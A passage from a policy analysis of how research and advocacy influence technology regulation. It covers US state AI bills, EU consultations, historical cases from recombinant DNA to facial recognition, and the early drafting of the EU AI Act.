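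Both groups want governments to start with rules that bring out information, and they differ more in emphasis than in first steps. The harder question is what to do about a serious risk while that information is being gathered. Suppose a rule would cost society $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm if a suspected risk is real. On those figures alone, the rule is worth having if the risk is more than 10% likely to be real. An official who insisted on 90% certainty would be treating the rule as if it cost $9 billion.

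Waiting to regulate can be reasonable, because an early rule may address the wrong problem and be hard to repeal, while a year of research might settle the matter at little expense. Waiting is less attractive if the harm is irreversible or if companies hold most of the evidence and have no reason to release it. People who agree on what a study found can therefore still disagree about whether it justifies a law. In the advocacy coalition framework, a person's standard of proof for regulation is probably closer to a policy core belief than to a secondary one, so another study may not change it.

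A similar dispute took place in Idaho in 2019 over software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. A bill would have required proof that such software was free of bias. A representative of the state's criminal defence lawyers objected that algorithmic bias was "a theoretical potential problem", while the unfairness of the existing bail system was real. The bill's supporters dropped the requirement and asked only for public access to the data and documents behind the software. The resulting law could help researchers find out whether the software was biased.

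### How AI became partisan in state legislatures

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines why some early AI bills won support from both parties and others did not. It covers three states, including Idaho, and draws on the hearings, speeches and votes on five bills, all of which became law.

| Bill | Main requirement | Who took part | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
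| Idaho, 2019, pretrial software | Public access to data and documents | A bail insurers' association helped draft it; defence lawyers objected | Unanimous after amendment |
| Illinois, 2019, video interviews | Employers must tell candidates about AI and get their consent | No witnesses at the House committee | Both parties |
| Illinois, 2021, hiring | Some employers must report applicants' race and ethnicity | Legislators argued over the burden on small businesses | Both parties, with some Republicans against |
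| Colorado, 2021, insurance | Insurers must test their systems and report the results | 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups in favour; insurers against; no academics | Party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022, facial recognition | Police and schools must pause new purchases | Six academics in favour; two industry witnesses against | Democrats and some Republicans |

Bills about transparency or privacy attracted both parties, while bills about racial bias tended to divide them. Republicans also accepted notice and consent requirements more readily than reporting duties. Jacobson and colleagues describe what they call "subsystem shopping", in which supporters choose a policy field for an issue, whereas in venue shopping they choose an institution. In Idaho, an ACLU representative told legislators about a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions. This presented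 the bill as a matter of government software rather than criminal justice and interested legislators who had opposed it.

AI policy offers many fields to choose from. Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* sorted 385 state bills into about 20 categories, and every state had at least one bill.

The Colorado cases are the best support for the framing prediction, because some vocal Republican opponents of the insurance bill supported the facial recognition bill a year later. But the two bills also faced different opposition. Insurers were organised and united against the first, while the industry sent only two witnesses against the second and users of the technology were divided. The six academics may have helped, or they may have faced weaker opposition. Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that passed, so they can't show how often a well-chosen frame failed.

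Jacobson and colleagues combined the cases with a survey of legislators from late 2021 and early 2022, after the email experiment on AI. Legislators ranked seven kinds of source by how much they should listen to them. On average, both parties ranked academics and think tanks second for AI's ethical and social effects and third for security and competitiveness. For AI policy in general, Democrats ranked them second and Republicans third. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did.

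About two-thirds of the legislators in the survey wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no clear difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats and only 38% of Republicans preferred formal government regulation to lighter oversight or self-regulation. Only 129 offices replied, about 2% of those invited, and about 43 of the respondents were Democrats. A percentage for such a small group could be off by 15 points through chance alone, so the survey could easily have missed moderate party differences. Large differences are more reliable, such as the one over police use of AI, where 51% of Democrats but 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

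These results mostly fit the prediction that positions are unsettled in a young field. However, Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may have accepted a notice rule because it imposed little burden and implicitly approved the use of AI in hiring, while Democrats may have seen it as a first step or as all they could pass. If so, the later disputes could have arisen without anyone changing their mind. A bipartisan vote for a weak bill is therefore poor evidence that research has persuaded either party.

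Economic conditions may also have affected which states acted. Jacobson and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Parinandi and colleagues, who found that unemployment and inflation explained the adoption of AI laws better than single-party control of state government did. Party and ideology played a growing role in how individual legislators voted, and the parties divided on consumer protection. A research group claiming credit for a state's early AI law should therefore consider whether economic conditions already made that law more likely.

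### Business and other groups in Europe

In *AI regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) analysed 505 submissions to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI, held the year before it proposed the AI Act. About 40% came from businesses and their associations. The questionnaire asked organisations to rate the importance of concerns about AI and of mandatory requirements, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). Tallberg and colleagues averaged the answers for each type of organisation.

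| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Support for strict requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic and research institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Nongovernmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Companies were less worried than other groups and wanted laxer rules, but they still rated the requirements as important. Technology firms supported strict requirements about as much as other businesses did. The gap between business and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors, which suggests that divisions may widen as the industry grows.

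This is weak evidence of opposing coalitions. Most respondents agreed that rules were needed and differed by less than one point on a five-point scale. But organisations can easily call human oversight "very important" before anyone has defined it, and companies that gave it a 5 could still have disputed the wording. Tallberg and colleagues quote one industry association's warning that strict liability would have a "chilling effect on innovation". They measured only what organisations wanted, not whether any of them coordinated or influenced the Act.

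Academic institutions' average answers were closer to those of nongovernmental organisations than to those of business on both measures. Evidence of risk may have led the academics to these answers, so the similarity does not show bias. But an official who sympathises with business could reasonably see a university centre as one more supporter of stricter rules, even if it belongs to no coalition.

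Justo-Hanani (2022), in *The politics of Artificial Intelligence regulation and governance reform in the European Union*, used process tracing to test three explanations of the EU's move to regulate: global economic competition, the EU's institutions, and the preferences of domestic actors. Justo-Hanani concluded that all three contributed at different stages. Research groups may still have had some influence, but anyone who claims that they did must also allow for these other causes.

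### Signs of coordination

Members of an advocacy coalition must coordinate as well as share beliefs. In *Narratives in the nascent policy subsystem of AI biometrics*, Stewart, Mullins and Greitens (2025) looked for coalitions in 130 comments that the White House received between October 2021 and January 2022. The comments were about technologies that identify people or infer their emotions and intentions from their bodies and behaviour. Public-interest nonprofits sent 44, academics 29, companies 27, trade associations 13, private citizens 13 and other governments 4.

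The commenters already held opposing beliefs about regulation. Stewart and colleagues judged that 69% of the comments favoured a larger central role for government in regulation and 31% opposed one. Yet the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Digital Democracy and the Consumer Federation of America submitted the only joint comment. Despite this disagreement, TechNet, a technology industry network, and some commenters who wanted more regulation both supported regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

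Stewart and colleagues take this as evidence of a young field without settled coalitions. They may be right, but groups that filed separate comments may still have worked together. Allies can share drafts in private, and they have a reason to file individually if they think ten letters will impress officials more than one letter with ten signatures.

They also used software to count emotional and analytical words. Academics and nonprofits used as much analytical language as companies, but they and private citizens used more negative words than companies did. Commenters who opposed regulation might cast an overreaching government as the villain, while those who favoured it might blame companies that ignored the harm they caused. The researchers did not test whether any of these narratives affected what the White House wrote.

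*The dynamics of AI policymaking in the US*, a conference paper co-written by Maya M. Müller-Perron, identifies two coalitions during the Biden administration: "innovation regulationists", who wanted minimal regulation, and "ethical regulationists", who wanted stricter controls. The labels summarize the main disagreement reasonably well, but less so after 2024, when conservatives divided over AI.

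The Daily Signal's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* describes a right-wing populist coalition that wants to protect jobs and includes Steve Bannon, a critic of President Trump's AI policy. On the other side, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a $100 million super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, to oppose strict AI rules. Urwin's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* reports that two former members of Congress, one from each party, then set up super PACs to support candidates who wanted stronger rules. Mitchell's *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations* (2026) reports that child-safety advocates and supporters of faster AI development both campaigned to influence Congress when the White House published proposals for a federal AI law in March 2026.

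### The "Frontier AI Legislators" group chat

Some legislators now coordinate directly. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy*, published in March 2026, describes "Frontier AI Legislators", a private Signal chat that New York State Assembly member Alex Bores founded in 2025. It had nine members from seven states, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, and none was a Republican. They shared and adapted bill language and compared what lobbyists were telling each of them.

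The chat affected at least one bill. Bores told Axios that the sponsors of New York's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, thought its section on third-party audits had become too weak. Others in the chat worried that lobbyists would treat the section as the most any state should require. Partly for that reason, Bores and the co-sponsor removed it and saved the subject for another bill.

This complicates process tracing. If the same unusual clause appears in a think tank's report and in the laws of three states, the think tank may have persuaded three legislatures, or just one legislator who shared the text with the others. The group would have mattered in both cases, but in the second, counting three independent successes would exaggerate the evidence. A missing clause can also mislead. The RAISE Act's sponsors removed a weak audit requirement to protect the chance of a stronger one, but someone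 who knew only that the act lacked a requirement might conclude that advocates of audits had failed to persuade them.

### Choosing between neutral expertise and alliance

By 2026 the United States had organised camps on AI, but probably not the stable coalitions that the advocacy coalition framework describes. Many alliances were only a year or two old, and their membership varied by issue. The Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium on state laws, for example, brought together people who would disagree about racial bias in insurance. For Europe, the 2020 consultation shows differences between types of organisation, but not who has worked together since. Surveying the same organisations every few years about their beliefs and whom they coordinate with would be a stronger test. Ingold and colleagues did one such survey for their Swiss cases.

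A research group has some reason to stay out of the camps while the field is unsettled. Legislators in both parties told Jacobson and colleagues that they valued academics and think tanks, at least on specific questions. This may matter most in a divided legislature, where a bill needs votes from both parties. But the survey is several years old, and ranking experts highly doesn't commit legislators to anything. They might still ignore a report that conflicted with their party's position.

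Allies can give a group a role in writing the bill. The bail insurers' association had a financial interest in the Idaho law and did not claim to be neutral, yet its director helped draft and amend it. A group trusted by one member of the legislators' chat could have its proposal read in seven states. However, joining a coalition might make Republicans harder to reach, which would matter little in California but a good deal in Congress. A group that is unsure has some reason to wait, because joining a coalition is probably easier than recovering a reputation for neutrality.

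A neutral tone may not keep a group out of a partisan dispute, because legislators also respond to the subject and the proposed remedy. In Colorado, even a careful, neutrally worded study of racial bias in insurance would have entered a partisan fight. A group could avoid such fights by concentrating on transparency, but it might then have to give up the policy it most wanted. Idaho's bill passed unanimously only after its supporters removed the requirement to show that the software was free of bias.

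## Earlier technologies: from recombinant DNA to facial recognition

Most AI laws are too new for anyone to know whether they will last. Arguments over older technologies have run for decades, long enough for historians to study archives and interview retired officials, and for some apparent victories to be reversed. This section compares six cases, including successes, failures and reversals: genetic engineering, missile defence, the ozone layer, encryption, Congress's own technology office and facial recognition.

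### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Some feared that an altered microbe might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, made four requests through the National Academy of Sciences. It asked scientists to stop two kinds of experiment until they understood the hazards, and to think carefully before doing a third. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of the field, to appoint a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed the moratorium.

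The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The fullest insider's account is *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Fredrickson became director of NIH in 1975 and so had a stake in the outcome. Berg chose the roughly 150 scientists who attended. On the third evening, lawyers explained how courts might hold laboratories liable for accidents, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up controlling the rules. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement. The next morning they voted, with only four or five against, to resume most of the work under safeguards that depended on the hazard.

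A day later, NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the scientists' provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. NIH issued full guidelines in 1976. Few research groups will ever have such good evidence that officials used their work.

But these experts were hardly outsiders. NIH paid for most of the conference, and one of the organisers, Maxine Singer, worked at NIH. They were also writing rules for their own laboratories, so they were not an independent research group in the sense used here. NIH could enforce the rules by withholding grants, without waiting for Congress. A closer parallel in AI would be the leading companies agreeing on safety rules for themselves, except that no single funder could cut off a company that broke them.

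Self-protection probably explains the haste and near-unanimity of 1975 better than it explains the scientists' decision to raise the alarm. A sceptic could say that they mainly wanted to prevent anyone else from regulating them, and their reaction to the lawyers supports this. So does the fact that the conference never formally discussed an open letter from a group called Science for the People, which argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely alone. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) points out that some scientists also had commercial hopes for the technique. But Berg had already postponed a worrying experiment of his own in 1971, when the dispute was still confined to biologists.

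For about five years after the agreement, cities, states and Congress debated bills on the research, and opponents asked courts to stop it. Congress passed none of its bills. Scientists at a 1977 conference concluded that the standard laboratory bacterium was very unlikely to become dangerous, and NIH substantially relaxed the rules from the end of 1978. An agency can loosen guidelines much more easily than a legislature can repeal a law, which was an advantage because the early fears had been excessive.

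### What an epistemic community is

Political scientists often explain cases like this with the idea of an epistemic community. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined one as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

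- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem and how policies would affect it;
- standards for judging evidence;
- a common policy project.

Such a community begins to gain influence when officials face a problem whose consequences they can't estimate, such as damage to the ozone layer. Officials turn to specialists to interpret the data, and that interpretation affects what they believe their country's interests are. If some of the specialists take posts in ministries or international bodies, their influence can last after the first crisis has passed.

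Members of an advocacy coalition, like those of an epistemic community, share beliefs and work for a policy, but they need not agree on what counts as good evidence. A church, a trade union and a chemist could belong to the same coalition. AI researchers disagree about how much evidence should precede AI regulation, which suggests that they do not yet form one epistemic community, though smaller groups of them may.

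Haas and the other contributors tested the theory by comparing officials' beliefs over time, and by comparing countries where a community was active with countries where it was not. The special issue covered five epistemic communities and two groups that resembled them. One contributor, John Ikenberry, studied the economists who helped plan the postwar economy and found that experts could agree only on matters removed from political conflict. Haas accepted that the balance of power between states still strongly limits how far they follow experts.

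### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

American strategists of the 1950s and 1960s concluded that defending cities against missiles could make nuclear war more likely. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and either could destroy 800 of the other's in a surprise attack. A defence that can stop 150 missiles is not much use against 1,000, but it would stop three-quarters of the 200 that the victim had left to fire back. Building the defence therefore makes striking first more tempting and gives the other country a reason to build more missiles. The strategists wanted both sides to limit their defences.

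Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that these analysts formed an epistemic community whose ideas changed what American leaders expected, spread to the Soviet Union, and ended up in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites, and a later protocol reduced this to one. No leader had experience of a war between two nuclear powers, so theory had unusual influence. Soviet leaders needed persuading. When US defense secretary Robert McNamara argued for limits on missile defenses at a 1967 summit, Premier Alexei Kosygin angrily objected that defense was moral and attack was not.

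The competing explanation is that the treaty suited both countries whatever their analysts thought. By 1972 each could build enough missiles to overwhelm any defence the other could afford, so a limit saved a great deal of money with little loss of security. Adler rejects this kind of explanation, but the order of events fits both accounts. Records showing that Soviet officials changed their minds before the military balance changed would support Adler's. Public opposition in the United States is another possible explanation. In the late 1960s residents protested against plans to put missile sites near their cities, and in 1969 the Senate came within one vote of stopping the programme. Scientists joined the protests and testified against the system, so it is hard to separate their influence from the public's.

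Adler found that the arms control community was made up of several factions, which shared enough common ground to oppose the same rivals. People who disagree about the long-term dangers of AI could likewise support the same reporting rule.

The treaty lasted thirty years, until President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, attention had turned to missiles from smaller states, and cooperation between American and Russian nuclear scientists had weakened. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis on their programmes in the 1990s, notes that many of these faltered and that people usually blame high-level politics. A network of experts can't sustain a policy by itself, even if its members still agree with each other.

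### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that protects the earth from ultraviolet light. Atmospheric scientists pressed governments to limit the gases. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Governments agreed to halve CFC production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and in 1990 they agreed to end it.

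Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, considers the CFC ban a clear success for an epistemic community. Haas drew on more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Kenya, and on government and United Nations files. The scientists gathered evidence, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both write their policies. By Haas's account, their most important achievement was influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, because this changed the situation for every other government and company.

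Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) gives companies a larger role. The solution was mainly technological, so the firms that could develop substitutes had power over what a treaty could require. In a cynical version of this argument, DuPont supported limits because it expected to profit from replacing its own product.

The timing is some evidence that the science mattered. DuPont accepted international limits in 1986, a year after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica and before anyone had established its cause. DuPont also said that it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. CFCs were cheap, and without regulation few customers would have paid more for a substitute. DuPont's commercial interest in substitutes therefore depended on regulation, which in turn depended on the scientists' evidence.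 If substitutes had been impossible, though, the same evidence would probably have produced a weaker treaty. Falkner also accepts that the view that governments forced the change is partly true.

Haas's account has a different weakness, which is whom it counts as members of the community. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a diagram based on Haas's work, includes Molina and Rowland but also two NASA scientists and two senior State Department officials, one of whom, Richard Benedick, led the American negotiators. The claim that the community influenced the United States is therefore partly a claim that some American officials influenced American policy. The chemists started the process, but they succeeded with the help of people inside government who could take their case into the negotiations.

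Unlike the other agreements, this one became stricter over time, as the evidence improved and substitutes reached the market. AI may not offer the same opportunity, because few proposed rules for frontier models would give developers a new product to sell in place of the old one.

### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed that telephones and computers use a government-designed encryption chip called Clipper. Federal agencies would keep copies of the keys and release them to investigators who had a court order, an arrangement called key escrow. Cryptographers and civil liberties groups wanted the government to drop the plan. Along with the software industry, they also wanted it to relax the rules against exporting strong encryption. The administration gave up on key escrow around the end of 1997 and relaxed the export rules soon afterwards.

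The best-known research finding came in 1994, when Matt Blaze of AT&T's Bell Laboratories discovered that a user could have the chip's strong encryption while making the government's access useless. Someone passed his paper to the *New York Times*, which put the story on its front page. EFF, a digital rights group that took part in the fight, cites the flaw and public opposition as reasons the chip failed, and says the proposal was dead by 1996.

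In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) makes a smaller claim, that his earlier paper may have sped up the chip's demise but key escrow would probably have failed anyway. A store of everyone's keys would have been an obvious target for thieves, and Clipper required expensive hardware when software could already do the job almost free. Blaze had nothing to gain from this modesty, which makes the claim more believable. He was not exactly an outsider, either. His employer, AT&T, was the only company that made a full product based on Clipper, and some of its executives were unhappy about the paper, but the managers of Bell Laboratories defended its publication.

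Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, tested four explanations for the end of key escrow: the spread of cryptographic knowledge, court cases, deadlock in Congress, and industry's fear of losing foreign customers. They asked 55 people for interviews in 2020 and 2021 and spoke to 11, including former officials, company representatives and campaigners. Most of the evidence supported the industry explanation. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the government's working group on encryption, said that "industry was the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Only one interviewee, a former technical director at the National Security Agency (NSA), doubted that industry had much influence, and he credited the court rulings and public anger over privacy.

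None of the 11 considered Blaze's discovery decisive, so it probably wasn't. The government also continued to promote key escrow for three years afterward. Jarvis and Martin conclude that technical criticism had at most a minor effect, because officials already accepted some loss of security in exchange for access.

That conclusion may be too strong. The interviewers asked everyone for the "determinant reason", which suits a single cause better than an alliance whose members needed each other. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, told them that "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community usually wins" and that privacy groups are much weaker alone. Researchers also helped industry make its case. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit with industry funding, coordinated a 1997 report by leading cryptographers on the risks of key escrow. Jim Dempsey, who worked there,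 said the report stopped the government from asking the public to trust its expertise. In 1996, a National Research Council study ordered by Congress had recommended that no law should bar any form of encryption within the United States. Marc Rotenberg, a privacy campaigner, thought the study was influential because people in Washington saw it as independent.

Some of the arguments that worked were not well tested. Industry said that foreigners would refuse to buy products to which the US government held the keys. Baker recalled that "nobody looked too closely" at this claim and suggested that companies could have stored the keys in each customer's own country. An independent group that allies with an industry may therefore win because of the industry's argument rather than its own research.

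The victory was also incomplete, and Rotenberg called key escrow one of those battles that "doesn't necessarily stay won". Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that the NSA had spent years secretly trying to weaken or get around commercial encryption. Governments have since proposed new ways to access encrypted messages.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own researchers to consult on such questions, at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. The OTA is a useful comparison with independent groups because it had regular access to Congress and a reputation for fairness, which many of them lack.

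A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and a council of outside experts advised it. For each study, OTA brought together experts and interested parties who disagreed, and it published options rather than recommendations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) explains that OTA took years to build trust. By 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. Board members also had their own aides working inside it. The board then stopped choosing staff and advisory panels. In 1984 OTA refused a Pentagon request to withdraw a paper on missile defence.

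OTA closed on 29 September 1995, after Republicans had won control of both chambers. There are three common explanations for the closure. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, blames conservative hostility to independent expertise. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment* attributes it to the new majority's promise to cut spending. The Federation of American Scientists says the office closed because too few members ever used it.

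Congress was cutting other expert staff too. A footnote in R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018) gives reductions since 1985 of 29% at the Congressional Research Service, 41% at the Government Accountability Office and 50% in House committee staff, so hostility to OTA in particular probably doesn't fully explain its closure. Demand may help explain why Congress abolished OTA but only shrank the others. Members depended on the Congressional Research Service for quick answers, while OTA wrote long technical studies that mainly served committees. Some Republicans, led by Representative Amo Houghton, tried to save OTA, but it had few regular users to defend it when the new majority was looking for cuts.

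Concern about AI has revived interest in the office. In autumn 2026, *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (Moran, Tudor, 2026) and the Federation of American Scientists argued for rebuilding it. On 29 October, four Democrats and one Republican introduced a House bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. According to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026), the new office would have to answer members' questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists from universities, companies or research groups for up to a year. The bill specifies no funding, and similar earlier bills did not advance.

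The two-week deadline should increase demand, but it could also weaken what made people trust OTA, because nobody can assemble a panel of opponents and negotiate a balanced report in that time. The Federation of American Scientists cites research showing that advice must be relevant, credible and fair to influence decisions, and that efforts to improve one of these qualities usually harm the others.

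Congress also has alternatives to reviving OTA. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) describes a study in which the National Academy of Public Administration, a body that advises on how government should work, recommended strengthening the existing agencies and adding a science adviser. The study did not evaluate bringing back OTA.

### Facial recognition

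With facial recognition, researchers measured a fault in an AI product, and governments and companies acted within a few years. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, published *Gender Shades*, which tested how accurately three companies' software classified faces as male or female, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The software misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

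This did not test whether software could identify a suspect, although people often cited it as if it had. In December 2019 the US standards agency NIST published results from tests that were closer to police use, covering 189 algorithms and millions of photographs. In one-to-one matching, many algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to mistake one person for another if the faces were Asian or African American than if they were white. Some of the best algorithms for searching a database showed no detectable difference between groups. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes bans, used the same tests to argue that the critics were wrong.

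Companies at first treated the findings as a technical problem, and the three that Buolamwini and Gebru had tested soon released more accurate versions of their software. Civil liberties groups wanted governments to stop using facial recognition altogether. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large US city to ban its own agencies from using it, and several others followed. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had begun a campaign for local control of police surveillance in 2016, before *Gender Shades*, so the proposal cannot have come from the research. *Gender Shades* did give the campaign a simple and memorable argument about race.

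On 25 May 2020, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests spread across the country. Between 8 and 11 June, IBM announced that it was leaving the general facial recognition business, Amazon stopped police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said that it would not sell to US police departments until there was a national law. The companies had known about the error rates for months or years, so the protests explain why they acted that week. But companies went on selling police other equipment. Facial recognition was probably the obvious product to give up because earlier research and campaigning had already linked it to racial injustice.

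The research may have determined what changed, and the protests when it changed. This fits Kingdon's account of focusing events, in which the argument is ready before the event. Some city bans would still have passed without the protests, since San Francisco's came a year earlier, but it is much harder to imagine the companies' pauses happening without them.

Many of the restrictions did not last. New Orleans banned police use in 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022. California's three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023. Virginia effectively barred local police from using the technology in 2021, then allowed it a year later if the software had scored at least 98% in a NIST test, with little variation between demographic groups. Rising crime had changed the politics, but a case for a ban that depends on error rates also gets weaker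 whenever the software improves. Critics who objected to mass surveillance even when it was accurate had a more durable argument, though perhaps fewer legislators agreed with it.

Virginia's second law complicates any count of research uptake. It included a measurement from independent testing in its text, a very clear case of instrumental use, but its purpose was to end a ban that many critics of the software had wanted.

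### Larger collections of cases

Other researchers have compared many more cases, mostly outside technology. In 2003 Julius Court and John Young of the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, reviewed fifty short case studies of research and policy in developing countries. They considered the political context, the quality of the evidence and the links between researchers and officials, and judged that the political context usually mattered most. They summarised the uptake of research as policymakers' demand for new ideas minus opposition to those ideas. In a 2009 book, Fred Carden examined 23 research projects funded by Canada's International Development Research Centre. He also stressed the government's receptiveness, which ranged from requesting the research to being hostile to it.

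Both results are consistent with OTA's closure despite its good reports, and with DellaVigna and colleagues' finding that stronger evidence made little difference to what cities adopted. The two results are less useful for prediction, because demand, like a policy window, is easiest to see in hindsight. The cases were also not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often research succeeds.

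The table below compares the six technology cases. For OTA, the experts' remedy was to keep the office or to bring it back.

| Case | Experts agreed on a remedy | Allies with power to act | Main industry | Sudden event | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Mostly | Yes, NIH | Small and new | None | Rules relaxed from 1978 |
| Missile defence | Enough to cooperate | Yes, in the US government | Contractors stood to lose work | None, but local protests | Treaty ended in 2002 |
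| Ozone | Increasingly | Yes, US negotiators | Resisted, then accepted limits | Antarctic ozone hole | Rules became stricter |
| Encryption | Yes, among most cryptographers | Some in Congress | On the researchers' side | None | New attempts at access |
| OTA | Mostly | Too few | No clear role | Change of party control | Not rebuilt by December 2026 |
| Facial recognition | On the errors, not on a ban | City councils | Largest firms paused sales | Murder of George Floyd | Several bans reversed |

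Six cases can disprove a rule more easily than they can establish one. Policy changed in three of them without a sudden event, so one is not necessary. Expert agreement is not sufficient, at least not quickly, because the government continued with key escrow for years after most cryptographers had rejected it. However, the table can't show which conditions work best together. Even if each of the four conditions had only two possible values, there would be 16 combinations, and six cases can cover at most six.

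In none of these cases did researchers defeat a large industry that remained united against them. Biotechnology companies barely existed in 1975, DuPont changed its position, and software firms opposed Clipper from the beginning. Success against a united industry may be rare, or may only take longer. Cigarette companies eventually lost, decades after the medical evidence was public. Developers of frontier models are wealthy, as the cigarette companies were, but they are not always united, so a researcher studying an AI law should check which of them opposed it.

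The cases are also famous, which makes them a poor guide to how often research changes policy. Historians seldom write about sound reports that officials ignored and everyone forgot, and there may be hundreds of those for every case like Asilomar.

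## How general-purpose models and compute thresholds entered the EU AI Act

The AI industry was divided over the European Union's AI Act, and readers can follow one decision from 2021 to 2026 through the Act's successive drafts. The final law covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's original proposal contained neither provision.

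EU laws need the agreement of the elected European Parliament and of the Council, where member states' governments vote. Each adopts its own changes to the Commission's proposal. Negotiators from all three institutions then meet in private "trilogues" to agree on one text.

### The argument before ChatGPT

On 21 April 2021, the Commission proposed banning some uses of AI and requiring checks on others that it considered high-risk, such as hiring. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains that the Commission adapted these checks from EU product safety law. A developer's duties depended on what a system was for, so it was unclear what they would be for a model with no single purpose, such as one that can write poems, sort job applications and answer medical questions.

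Researchers objected to the Commission's proposal within four months. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, expected future systems to be more general than GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. In its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* of 4 August 2021, it asked for an assessment of all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses. Six days later, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), academics at Cambridge and Valencia, asked in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation* which company would have to comply if one adapted another's general model for use in healthcare. They urged the Commission to settle this "before these systems become more dominant in the market".

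The first official response was an exemption, which Slovenia, then chairing the Council's meetings, circulated in late 2021. Under the new Article 52a, a general-purpose system would not fall under the Act merely because someone sold or used it. *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the clause and some early reactions. One commenter thought it would leave developers of general AI basically unregulated. Another called it a double-edged sword, because it weakened the law but also made it possible to write duties that applied only to general-purpose systems.

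In May 2022 the institute tried to use that opening. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) proposed a definition and three new articles, including a requirement for an independent assessment before a system went on sale. Although the institute is best known for warning about catastrophic risks, its first argument was economic. It cited ALLAI, a Dutch organisation concerned with responsible AI, which had warned that exempting developers would leave small European companies responsible for making American models comply with the law.

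Other groups took up the same point. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) describes an October 2022 letter in which ten civil society organisations, including the digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now, called for developers and users to share responsibility. Mozilla (2022) warned in a November brief that the existing proposals could put the burden on smaller firms. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

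### Two drafts and a dispute

The Council adopted its position unanimously in December 2022, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024). It had dropped the exemption and wanted some of the high-risk requirements to apply to general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to work out the details later. The member states' ambassadors had approved the text on 18 November, twelve days before ChatGPT's release, so the release did not prompt the Council's position.

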